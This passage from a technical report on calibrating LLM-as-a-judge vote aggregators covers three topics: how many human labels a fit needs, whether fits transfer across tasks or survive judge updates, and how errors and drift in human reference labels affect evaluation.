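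The ranges that Dadkhahi and colleagues report combine variation from the data with variation from the optimiser, since each split had its own calibration set and its own optimiser runs. Afrin and Shihab come closer to isolating the effect of the data. They used ten random splits to measure how much Platt scaling fitted on one task reduced the squared error of the probabilities on another. The average reduction ranged from 0.019 to 0.060. Their log loss was convex, so poor local minima can't explain this threefold difference.

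## How many labels are needed and whether a fit carries over

A fitted aggregator with three parameters needs few labels, and labels beyond about the first hundred hardly help. But even a well-estimated fit can fail on another task or after an update to the judge.

### From 20 labels to 200

Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted their aggregator to calibration sets of 20 to 200 items, in steps of 20, and measured MAE on a fixed number of other items. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. On English-to-German translation and on Math, MAE fell steeply until the calibration set had 60 to 80 items. Beyond about 100 items, it changed by less than 0.002. The results were similar on the other six tasks.

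Most of the benefit comes even earlier, with the first 20 labels bringing roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the improvement from 200. On English to German, majority vote had an MAE of 0.651, while the fitted aggregator had an MAE of about 0.60 with 20 labels and about 0.58 with 200. On Math, the figures were 0.398, about 0.30 and about 0.28.

The main experiments used 5 per cent of each dataset for calibration. The paper describes this as typically 50 to 100 items and well inside the stable range, but only Chinese to English, with 92 items, was well inside it. Five tasks had 50 items and Precise IF had 48, slightly too few to reach the plateau. English to German had only about 26, on the steep part of the curve, so the main results may understate what the method can do there, though only by about 0.01.

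An average over 100 splits also doesn't show how large the error can be with an unlucky calibration set. An evaluator has only one calibration set, and the paper doesn't report how much the error varied between sets of the same size.

### Why three parameters need so few

A standard approximation in statistics gives the cost of estimating parameters from a limited sample. If a model has *p* parameters and the evaluator fits them to *N* labels by log loss, the expected extra loss on new items is about

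*p* / (2*N*),

compared with the best that the same formula could achieve with unlimited labels. With three parameters, this is 0.075 for 20 labels, 0.025 for 60, 0.015 for 100 and 0.0075 for 200. Going from 20 labels to 60 therefore saves nearly seven times as much as going from 100 to 200. A model with 30 parameters would need 600 labels to reach the same 0.025. Panels need more labels for a further reason, since *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* also sets some aside for ranking the judges and choosing the aggregator.

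When more labels stop improving one formula, a more flexible formula may still improve. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight-line correction of judge scores with a neural network that can fit any smooth curve. The straight line has three parameters, including the size of the remaining error, and Morandi estimates that it stops improving after roughly 30 to 50 labels. The two methods had about the same MAE with 100 labels, but with 1,500 the network reached 0.320 and the straight line 0.359, because the judge's bias followed a curve. Morandi built that curve into a simulated judge and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish how many labels the network would need to do better with a real judge.

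The number of labels in the rarer category matters more than the total. A set of 20 Chinese-to-English pairs contains fewer than four ties on average, and the aggregator's tendency to predict ties has to be fitted from those few pairs. A rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome per parameter, so three parameters would need 30 cases. That takes 60 items if half of the labels are ties, and about 165 if 18 per cent are.

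The rule is rough. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* notes that recommendations from simulations range from 5 to 20 cases per parameter, and that the influential early simulations used data on only 673 patients and a single model. Those early simulations also measured the accuracy of the coefficients rather than of the predictions. MAE on Chinese to English levelled off well before 165 labels, so the verdicts evidently need less precision than the rule is meant to provide.

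*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, which deals with outcomes in more than two categories, aims instead for little overfitting and sufficiently precise predictions. Even the overall share of ties is hard to estimate precisely from 50 labels. If the true share is 18 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 12 or 24 per cent.

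When there are very few human labels, fitting can start from the judges' own votes. *DIAL* (2026) combines the votes of up to 21 judges with a small number of human comparisons. With few comparisons, a model fitted to them alone often had no finite best parameters, while methods that started from the judges' consensus still worked well. These methods depend on the consensus being roughly right, so they are risky where the judges share a bias.

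### Borrowing a fit from another task

Dadkhahi and colleagues also tested whether labels from one task can replace labels from another. They fitted the aggregator on each of the eight tasks and applied it to the other seven.

Most of the numbers in their chart of the results are negative, and these must mean that the error rose. The chart describes its numbers as changes in MAE, so a negative one would normally mean an improvement. But the entry for the Chinese-to-English fit on Ties is −0.189, and the MAE of that task's own fit is only about 0.08. An improvement of that size would put the error below zero, which is impossible. The text also describes transfer from Factuality to the other RewardBench 2 tasks as poor, and those entries are clearly negative.

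The table below reverses the signs, so a positive number is the increase in MAE from using a borrowed fit.

| Used on ↓, fitted on → | En–De | Zh–En | Factuality | Focus | Math | Precise IF | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0 | 0.002 | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.011 | −0.003 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Chinese–English | 0.025 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.093 |
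| Factuality | 0.131 | 0.203 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Focus | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.023 | −0.004 | 0.017 |
| Math | 0.099 | 0.159 | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0 | 0.027 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| Precise IF | 0.089 | 0.171 | 0.040 | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0 | −0.008 | 0.002 |
| Safety | 0.093 | 0.142 | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Ties | 0.110 | 0.189 | 0.089 | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.011 | −0.006 | 0 |

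Using the Chinese-to-English fit on the RewardBench 2 tasks raises MAE by 0.142 to 0.203 over each task's own fit. If these figures are for 12 votes per pair, which the paper doesn't state, the Chinese-to-English fit would do worse on all six tasks than majority vote, which needs no labels. On Math, for example, its MAE would be 0.285 + 0.159 = 0.444, compared with 0.384 for majority vote. In the other direction, none of the six RewardBench 2 fits would beat majority vote on Chinese to English.

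A fit from any one of Focus, Math and Safety works almost as well on the other two as their own fits do. Fits from all three do slightly better on Precise IF than its own fit does. With only 48 labels, a task's own fit is noisy, so a fit from a similar enough task can be better. An evaluator with several similar tasks could probably improve the fit by pooling their labels.

Dadkhahi and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the tasks into three regimes. In Math, Focus, Safety and Ties, the judge picks a winner too often, and the fit corrects this strongly by adding ties. In the two translation tasks and Precise IF, the fit corrects less strongly. Factuality is the only task in the third regime. Its judge almost never calls a tie, and its fitted parameters don't suit other tasks.

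Precise IF doesn't fit this scheme, because the Chinese-to-English fit, supposedly from the same regime, loses more on it than on Math. The weight of a tie on pairs without tie votes is a better guide. It roughly predicts the losses on Chinese to English, which has a weight of 0.11. The English-to-German fit, with a weight of 0.39, loses 0.025 there. The fits from Precise IF and Ties, with weights of 3.8 and 3.4, lose 0.071 and 0.093, and those from Safety, Focus and Math, with weights from 4.7 to 10, lose a little over 0.10.

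Factuality remains odd because transfer works in only one direction. Using the Focus fit on Factuality raises the error by 0.008, while using the Factuality fit on Focus raises it by 0.089. One likely reason is that calling every Factuality pair a tie is almost as good as using the fitted aggregator, so very different parameters give nearly the same error there. Small calibration sets then produce widely varying fits, many of which do badly on tasks where the votes are more informative.

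### When only the mix of labels changes

A borrowed fit can fail because ties are more or less common in the new data. If nothing else has changed, the evaluator can correct the fit without collecting new votes. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a tie against "first better" are

P(tie | votes) / P(first better | votes) = [P(votes | tie) / P(votes | first better)] × [P(tie) / P(first better)].

The first ratio on the right describes how the judge votes on equal and unequal pairs. It stays the same if only the mix of pairs changes. The second ratio is the mix itself. In the Davidson model, the logarithm of the left side is η<sub>0</sub> + γ*t* − β*s*, so a new mix simply adds a constant, which belongs in η<sub>0</sub>. Write π for the share of ties, and assume that the two kinds of winner stay in the same proportion to each other. Then

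new η<sub>0</sub> = old η<sub>0</sub> + ln[π<sub>new</sub>/(1 − π<sub>new</sub>)] − ln[π<sub>old</sub>/(1 − π<sub>old</sub>)].

If the share of ties falls from 50 to 18 per cent, η<sub>0</sub> changes by ln(0.18/0.82) − ln 1 = −1.5. This reduces the weight of a tie to 22 per cent of its old value and leaves β and γ unchanged. Under the average Math fit, an 11–0–1 tally gave a tie a probability of 0.604. The correction lowers this to 0.251 and raises the probability of "first better" from 0.386 to 0.731, so the verdict changes from a tie to "first better".

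*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measures the error that results when the share of positive labels differs between the calibration data and the new data and nothing corrects for it. Its calibrator converts judge scores into expected labels. The estimated average was 0.14 too low when 30 per cent of the calibration labels were positive, and 0.14 too high when 70 per cent were. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves for the share of positives in the new data, had an average bias below 0.007.

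Real tasks usually differ in more than their mix of labels. For a pair without tie votes, the average Math fit gives a tie a weight of 10 and the average Chinese-to-English fit gives it 0.11, a difference of 4.5 on the natural-log scale. The different shares of ties account for only 1.5 of this. Much of the rest probably comes from the prompts, since the translation prompt makes a tie the default and the Math prompt doesn't.

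*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found the same in a related problem, predicting whether an AI agent will succeed or fail at a task. It tested its predictions on agents from models left out of the fit. Correcting for each model's true success rate reduced the overall calibration gap for failures from 0.106 to 0.042, but the gaps still differed widely between the nine usable models, and some remained large. The spread between models fell from 0.213 to 0.165 for successes and stayed at 0.158 for failures.

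### Thirteen judges in eight domains

In the largest test of whether a judge's fit carries over, Afrin and Shihab had judges state the probability that an answer was correct, then tested whether a correction fitted in one domain improved those probabilities in another. The eight domains were school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, summarisation, programming, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning.

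The main judges were eight small open models. As a check, the researchers added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two small models wrote the answers, and the combinations gave 1,176 transfers. Each domain had only 40 items. Each fit used either 24 labels from the old domain or 16 from the new one, and the researchers measured its Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) on 24 other items.

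The table shows results for the eight main judges. Negative changes are improvements over the uncorrected probabilities, and "made worse" is the share of transfers in which the correction increased the error.

| Correction | Labels come from | Change, first answer model | Made worse | Change, second answer model | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one other domain | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
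| Beta calibration | one other domain | −0.046 | 34% | −0.051 | 25% |
| Isotonic regression | one other domain | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature scaling | one other domain | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | new domain, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | new domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |

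Sixteen labels from the new domain gave better results than 24 from another domain for both methods that the researchers fitted on each set. Temperature scaling also transferred to the new domain much better than Platt scaling did. Temperature scaling has no shift parameter, so it can't carry over the old domain's share of correct answers.

These improvements are less impressive than they look. The main judges' uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414 on the first model's answers, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Switching to that constant answer would improve the score by 0.164, more than any correction in the table except temperature scaling with labels from the new domain. For these weak judges, most of the benefit came from making overconfident probabilities much less extreme.

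The stronger judges are more relevant to current practice. The four larger open models started with an error of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised it by 0.018 on average, while fitting on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. The fit from another domain raised its error by 0.052, and the fit on new labels lowered it by the same amount. This was a single judge, so the numbers are only suggestive, but a correction borrowed from another domain can do more harm to a good judge.

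Afrin and Shihab also tried to fit without new labels. One method estimated the new mix of labels from the judge's scores alone and adjusted Platt scaling to match. It worked on artificial data in which only the mix had changed, but on real transfers it increased the error by 0.023 and made 49 per cent of them worse. Another method gave more weight to old items that resembled the new ones. This had no effect, because a simple classifier could separate the domains almost perfectly and hardly any old items resembled the new ones.

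The difference in accuracy between two domains doesn't predict whether a fit will transfer either. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25 for the first answer model, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 for the second. Afrin and Shihab prove that this difference alone can't determine whether a fit will transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25 per cent chance of being correct and the other half 75 per cent, and these probabilities are right. In a new domain, it gives the same probabilities equally often, but the answers it rates at 25 per cent are correct 75 per cent of the time, and those it rates at 75 per cent are correct 25 per cent of the time. Accuracy is 50 per cent in both domains and the distribution of scores is the same, but every probability in the new domain is wrong by 50 percentage points.

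For the same reason, a new relation between votes and truth requires new human labels. The votes look the same whether the relation has held or reversed, so no calculation on votes alone can tell which happened. Even with 1,024 labels, a formal test based on accuracy differences detected only 13 per cent of the harmful transfers, whereas 16 labels were enough to fit a useful correction.

### After an update to the judge

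A new judge version can change the votes on exactly the same items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score 348 machine-learning research proposals. The updates had three quite different effects:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and mostly kept the order of the proposals.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Its average hardly moved, but many proposals changed places.
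- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one.

Refitting can correct the first kind of change. The third kind leaves an aggregator almost no usable information, so Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge. A reworded prompt partly restored Mistral's range of scores but had little effect on the older version, so an evaluator has to test each combination of model and prompt.

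It is hard to guess whether a new judge will be stricter or more lenient than the old one. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same proposals, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared sizes of Qwen3 and successive MiniMax releases. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next was a reliable gain.

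Zhang and Yang used 40 proposals to fit formulas that convert old scores into new ones. The best formula for Qwen lowered the error in predicting the new score only from 0.833 to 0.811, and for Gemma every formula was worse than leaving the old scores unchanged. A formula based only on the old score can't separate two proposals that have the same old score but different new ones.

The human labels stay valid because the items haven't changed, so the evaluator only has to rerun the judge on the old calibration set and refit the aggregator. This requires model calls but no new annotation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* mentions that industry guidance recommends rerunning the same labelled set when the judge changes. A new prompt also calls for a rerun and refit. Dadkhahi and colleagues refitted the aggregator for each of two translation prompts, one of which produced too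 many ties and the other too few. They didn't test one prompt's fit on the other's votes, but it would probably correct them in the wrong direction.

Some updates to the judge come without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors for them by having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. The paper tested this in simulations based on a real switch between two Gemini models, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 labelled items rescored at a slow rate, the method detected the change in only 7 per cent of runs. With 200 items and four times as many rescorings, it detected the change in every run on one dataset and in 83 per cent on another. Detecting a small change can therefore take more labels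 than fitting the aggregator did.

Frequent checks also need a test that stays valid however often it is repeated. An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level, run after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li uses a test that meets this requirement, and its false-alarm rate was 3 per cent.

### When to refit

The evaluator also needs fresh labels from time to time, because a fixed set of old items can't reveal a change in the items themselves. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge for which people relabel about 300 items every week. If the judge's agreement with the majority of raters is more than two standard deviations below a typical rater's, the team revises the judge's instructions. Someone reviews the new version before it goes live, and the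 team keeps the old one in case it has to switch back. Kleinkop and colleagues compared updates on a fixed schedule with updates triggered by recent errors, and found no timing that worked best everywhere.

For an aggregator with three parameters, refitting is so cheap that the rule can depend mainly on what has changed:

| What changed | What to collect | What to refit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version, prompt, temperature or number of votes | New votes on the old labelled items | All three parameters |
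| Only the share of ties | About 50 new labels, to estimate the share | η<sub>0</sub> |
| The task, or the models that wrote the answers | 60 to 100 new labels, and more if ties or winners are rare | All three parameters |
| Nothing known | About 50 new labels at regular intervals | Nothing, unless the check below fails |

Using the second row requires some evidence that only the share of ties has changed, which new labels can provide. Correcting η<sub>0</sub> is reasonable if the judge votes much as it did before, both on tied pairs and on pairs with a winner. Otherwise the evaluator should treat the data as a new task. New answer models belong in the third row because a judge's error rates can differ from one answer model to another.

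For the regular check, the evaluator can compare the share of ties in the new labels with the share in the old ones, and the aggregator's MAE with that of majority vote. The fit needs attention if the share of ties has moved by more than two standard errors or if majority vote now does as well as the aggregator. With 50 old and 50 new labels, the check would usually detect a fall in ties from 50 to 18 per cent (3.6 standard errors). It would usually miss a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, but a fall of that size changes η<sub>0</sub> by only 0.4.

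If the result is unclear, the evaluator can refit with a penalty for moving away from the old parameters, so that a few new labels change the fit only slightly.

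## What the reference labels measure

Refitting an aggregator makes it agree with its labels again, but if the labels are wrong, the aggregator will be wrong too. The harm depends on whether the annotators make random mistakes or all make the same ones.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose 100 pairs of translations all get the tally 11–0–1. In 70 of them, the first translation is better. In the other 30, the first reads more smoothly but gets the meaning wrong, so the second is better. The correct probability of "first better" for this tally is therefore 0.70. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each of three kinds of annotator would label "first better".

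| Annotators | One annotator per pair | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong at random on 10% of pairs | 66 | 70 |
| Judge by smoothness alone | 100 | 100 |

Random mistakes switch seven labels away from the first translation and three to it, so the fitted probability moves from 0.70 towards one half. Taking the majority of five annotators moves it back towards 0.70. If the annotators judge by smoothness, the probability goes to 1, and adding more annotators who do the same doesn't change it. Held-out labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem, because the aggregator would predict those labels perfectly.

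Random mistakes can also produce false ties, because under Dadkhahi and colleagues' rule a response wins only if its probability of being better exceeds one half. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.55 for "first better", 0.25 for a tie and 0.20 for "second better", and annotators answer three pairs in ten at random, with equal chances for each label. The fitted probability of "first better" is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.485, so the verdict becomes a tie. An evaluator who knows how often annotators answer at random can recover the true probability by calculating (0.485 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.55.

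Real annotators do share mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to trust an answer because it listed many sources, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant. A judge with the same weakness will look more accurate than it is when compared with such evaluators' labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations from a safety benchmark in which the majority of human annotators disagreed about intent with the majority of a panel of three frontier models, and found two systematic kinds of annotator failure. The three models were unanimous more often than three humans were, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because models share mistakes too.

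### When several ratings are reasonable

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. A comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke between friends. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating, because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most rating tasks hide this indeterminacy by forcing a single choice. A task can instead ask for a response set, which lists every rating the rater finds reasonable.

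Three imaginary comments show what a forced choice hides. Raters who find both ratings reasonable pick one at random.

| Comment | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

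The forced choices are identical, but a moderator who removes every comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic would remove A and C and keep B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be worked out from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem right.

This affects which judge looks best, because humans and models may settle such cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 11 rating tasks that included toxicity, factual consistency and summary quality. Each model rated each item ten times in each format. They then estimated how often a model that chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For summary fluency, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

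They next measured how much an evaluator loses by choosing the judge that agrees best with human ratings instead of the one that does best at the eventual job, which was either filtering out bad content or estimating how common it is. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the abstract of the final conference version, Guerdan and colleagues report nine models and a largest gap of 31 per cent. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one common agreement measure, but choosing it added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

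These results depend on simulated human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied how often a rater who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their proposed measure until that rate reached about 0.2 to 0.3. They also scored both jobs by response sets, which favours a measure built on them. The experiments show that forced choice can badly mislead an evaluator, but how often it does so in practice depends on that rate, which the researchers didn't measure in humans.

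Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the rating task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They would then compare the share of humans who include each answer with the share of the judge's runs that do, using mean squared error. For an existing set of forced choices, they suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small subset. In their simulations, 100 of these paired ratings did almost as well as complete response sets.

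In pairwise comparisons, a tie option can serve as a "maybe" if the instructions define it. Without a definition, one annotator may use it for answers of equal quality and another for answers with different strengths that are hard to compare. A fitted aggregator can adjust for an average difference between how the judge and the annotators use ties, but it can't distinguish between these two kinds of tie.

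### Four sources of labels

The cheapest source of labels is a single annotator, but an aggregator fitted to one person's labels learns that person's habits. If the annotator isn't an expert, the judge may already be the better rater. In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, reported that automatic graders matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and about as accurate as a senior researcher. The trainees had practised for a semester, but the texts were in English and none of the annotators was a native speaker.

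Taking the majority label from several annotators removes many random mistakes but hides how close the vote was. When two translations are compared, six ratings for the first give the same label as three for the first, two for a tie and one for the second. Dadkhahi and colleagues object to majority vote because it hides the size of a judge's lead, but they use it to merge their six human ratings.

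Three of those six ratings came from people who compared the two translations directly. The other three came from MQM, in which expert raters mark the errors in each translation and the errors determine its score, so raters have to justify a preference by marking errors. Dadkhahi and colleagues converted the difference between the two scores into a preference or a tie, but they don't give a minimum difference for a preference. If any difference counted, one trivial error could produce a preference where a person comparing the translations directly would call them equal. The conversion may therefore partly explain the low share of ties (18 per cent) in the Chinese-to-English data.

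Labels from an answer key, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, avoid annotators' mistakes but measure only what the key covers. In Zhao and colleagues' pairs, both answers reach the right conclusion, so every pair would be a tie under an answer key, yet annotators usually preferred the answer with the complete reasoning. The ties that Dadkhahi and colleagues constructed from RewardBench 2 have the same limitation, because two unacceptable answers count as equal even if one is much worse.

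Labels from any source are of little use for fitting an aggregator if they are nearly all the same. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of human fluency scores in SummEval were 5 out of 5. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would match 88 per cent of the scores, and a calibration set of 50 scores would contain only about six below 5. Google's Gemini Flash gave a 5 to 1 per cent of the summaries. After seeing four labelled examples, it gave a 5 to 68 per cent, which is closer to the human rate but doesn't show that it gave 5s to the same summaries as the humans did.

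### Closer to the consensus than most raters

The fitted aggregator was only 60.7 per cent accurate on Chinese-to-English translation, where always answering "first better" would score 41 per cent. Human raters often disagree about these translations too. Dadkhahi and colleagues left out each of the eight raters in turn, took the majority of the others as the reference label, and measured how often the excluded rater and the fitted judge each matched it. The table shows the results with 12 votes.

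| Rater left out | Rater's agreement with the others | Judge's agreement with the others | Judge's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 54.6% | 51.1% | −3.5 |
| R2 | 56.7% | 57.3% | 0.6 |
| R3 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 0.3 |
| R4 | 53.0% | 54.9% | 1.9 |
| R5 | 50.4% | 55.4% | 5.0 |
| R6 | 49.7% | 57.0% | 7.3 |
| R7 | 51.1% | 58.9% | 7.8 |
| R8 | 50.3% | 62.4% | 12.1 |

The judge beat seven of the eight raters, compared with four when it had only two votes. Each rater labelled about 1,400 pairs on average (six ratings for each of 1,835 pairs), so chance alone could produce a lead of about three points. The judge clearly beat four raters, roughly matched the three it led by small margins, and probably lost to R1.

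The judge also had an advantage over the human raters, because its aggregator had learned from consensus labels how often this group calls a tie. A rater who used ties more or less often than the others lost points for it. A fairer test would adjust each rater's use of ties in the same way, or include the judge's unfitted majority vote.

The test supports using the fitted judge in place of one more rater from the same group, but it can't show that the judge is right where the group is wrong. Suppose there are no ties and the consensus picks the wrong translation in 20 per cent of pairs. An expert who is never wrong would agree with the consensus 80 per cent of the time, while a judge that shares the group's habits might agree 95 per cent of the time. The test would then put the judge 15 points ahead of the expert. But if the judge is equally likely to disagree with the consensus whether the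 consensus is right or wrong, it picks the better translation in only 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77 per cent of pairs.

### Annotators who change their criteria

Annotators may also work out what they want only as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine developers graded the output of a prompt that extracted well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One developer twice graded an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

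If a labeler's criteria change partway through a calibration set, the early labels follow different rules from the late ones. Regrading the first 20 or so items at the end would reduce the problem. Randomly splitting the items between calibration and evaluation also prevents fitting to one standard and testing on another.

Experience doesn't necessarily settle the criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not clearly more accurate, and some confused correctness with depth. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a milder case. After experts reviewed a chatbot's output, the chatbot team clarified the wording and scales of its criteria but made no major structural changes.

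The best measurements of how ratings change over time come from Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, taken from a published paper, appeared in both rounds without warning. The correlation between its two overall ratings was only 0.586, so even a judge that predicted each researcher's average opinion exactly would correlate at only about √0.586 = 0.77 with a single rating. However, the importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

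Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10 than the earlier ones. But the repeated idea's score had risen by 0.44 points, and after correcting for each researcher's own change, the difference between the new and earlier ideas was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

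This is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. The interval for the 0.44-point rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group's standard may not have moved. Inconsistent individuals act like random mistakes and flatten the aggregator's fitted probabilities, whereas a shift in the group's standard acts like a mistake that all the raters share. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round so that an evaluator can measure both.

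In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who annotated three Sumerian myths several times, months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently. The changes followed a pattern, in which the same sequence of labels tended to start one segment earlier or later. Because the study covered only one reader, it is unclear how common this is.

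### Fitting to every rating

An evaluator who has several ratings per item doesn't have to merge them into one label. Let *q*<sub>+</sub> and *q*<sub>−</sub> be the shares of raters who prefer the first and the second answer. The DRPS averaged over the raters is then

(*p*<sub>−</sub> − *q*<sub>−</sub>)² + (*p*<sub>+</sub> − *q*<sub>+</sub>)² + a constant,

where the constant depends only on the ratings. Minimising this average fits the aggregator to the distribution of human ratings. Existing software can do it if the evaluator enters each of six ratings as a separate item with a weight of one sixth. The calibration set still counts as 50 pairs, not 300, because six opinions about one pair provide no information about other pairs.

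Log loss works in the same way. Averaged over all the human ratings, it equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the human distribution to the predicted one, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this divergence when only forced choices are available, but they used it to choose between judges. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted only to consensus labels. Neither group tested whether fitting to all the human ratings gives a better aggregator.

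The fitted probabilities also now predict the rating of a randomly chosen person instead of the consensus. Suppose 45 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, 30 per cent call a tie and 25 per cent prefer the second. A large enough group would almost always produce the consensus label "first better", but the rule that minimises MAE returns a tie because neither answer has a majority. Someone who wants to predict the consensus should therefore still fit to consensus labels.

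Extra ratings are most useful on disputed items. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, used additional annotators for its two most subjective criteria. An evaluator can also collect two ratings per item and add a third only where they differ. If the first two raters agree on half of 50 items, this takes 125 ratings instead of 150 and gives the same median labels as three ratings on every item. However, it slightly distorts the recorded share of raters who prefer each answer. For a pair where 70 per cent of raters prefer the first answer and the rest prefer the second, the average recorded share for the first would be 73 per cent.

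Finding shared mistakes requires someone with better information, such as an expert who marks errors or checks facts. The expert can start with the items where all the judge's votes disagree with the label. But correcting only those labels would bias the set towards the judge, since mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators would remain. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the other items. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the evaluator should rewrite the instructions and have the whole set labelled again.

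## How to test a fitted aggregator

A fitted aggregator has an advantage over majority vote even without using the votes, because the calibration labels show how common ties are. A good test measures this advantage separately from what the aggregator learns from the votes. In a good test, the evaluation labels also don't influence any choice that shapes the aggregator, including choices that don't look like fitting.

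### Calling every pair a tie

The simplest rule that uses labels ignores the votes and returns the same verdict for every pair. If that verdict is a tie, its error is 0 on pairs labelled as ties and 1 on all others, so its MAE is one minus the share of ties. The table compares this rule with the results that Dadkhahi and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 votes.

| Task | Always a tie | Majority vote | Fitted aggregator | Fitted compared with always a tie |
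|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.451 | −3% |
| Precise IF | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.414 | −17% |
| English–German | 0.763 | 0.648 | 0.588 | −23% |
| Chinese–English | 0.817 | 0.527 | 0.497 | −39% |
| Math | 0.502 | 0.384 | 0.285 | −43% |
| Focus | 0.505 | 0.403 | 0.287 | −43% |
| Safety | 0.502 | 0.402 | 0.285 | −43% |
| Ties | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.081 | −71% |

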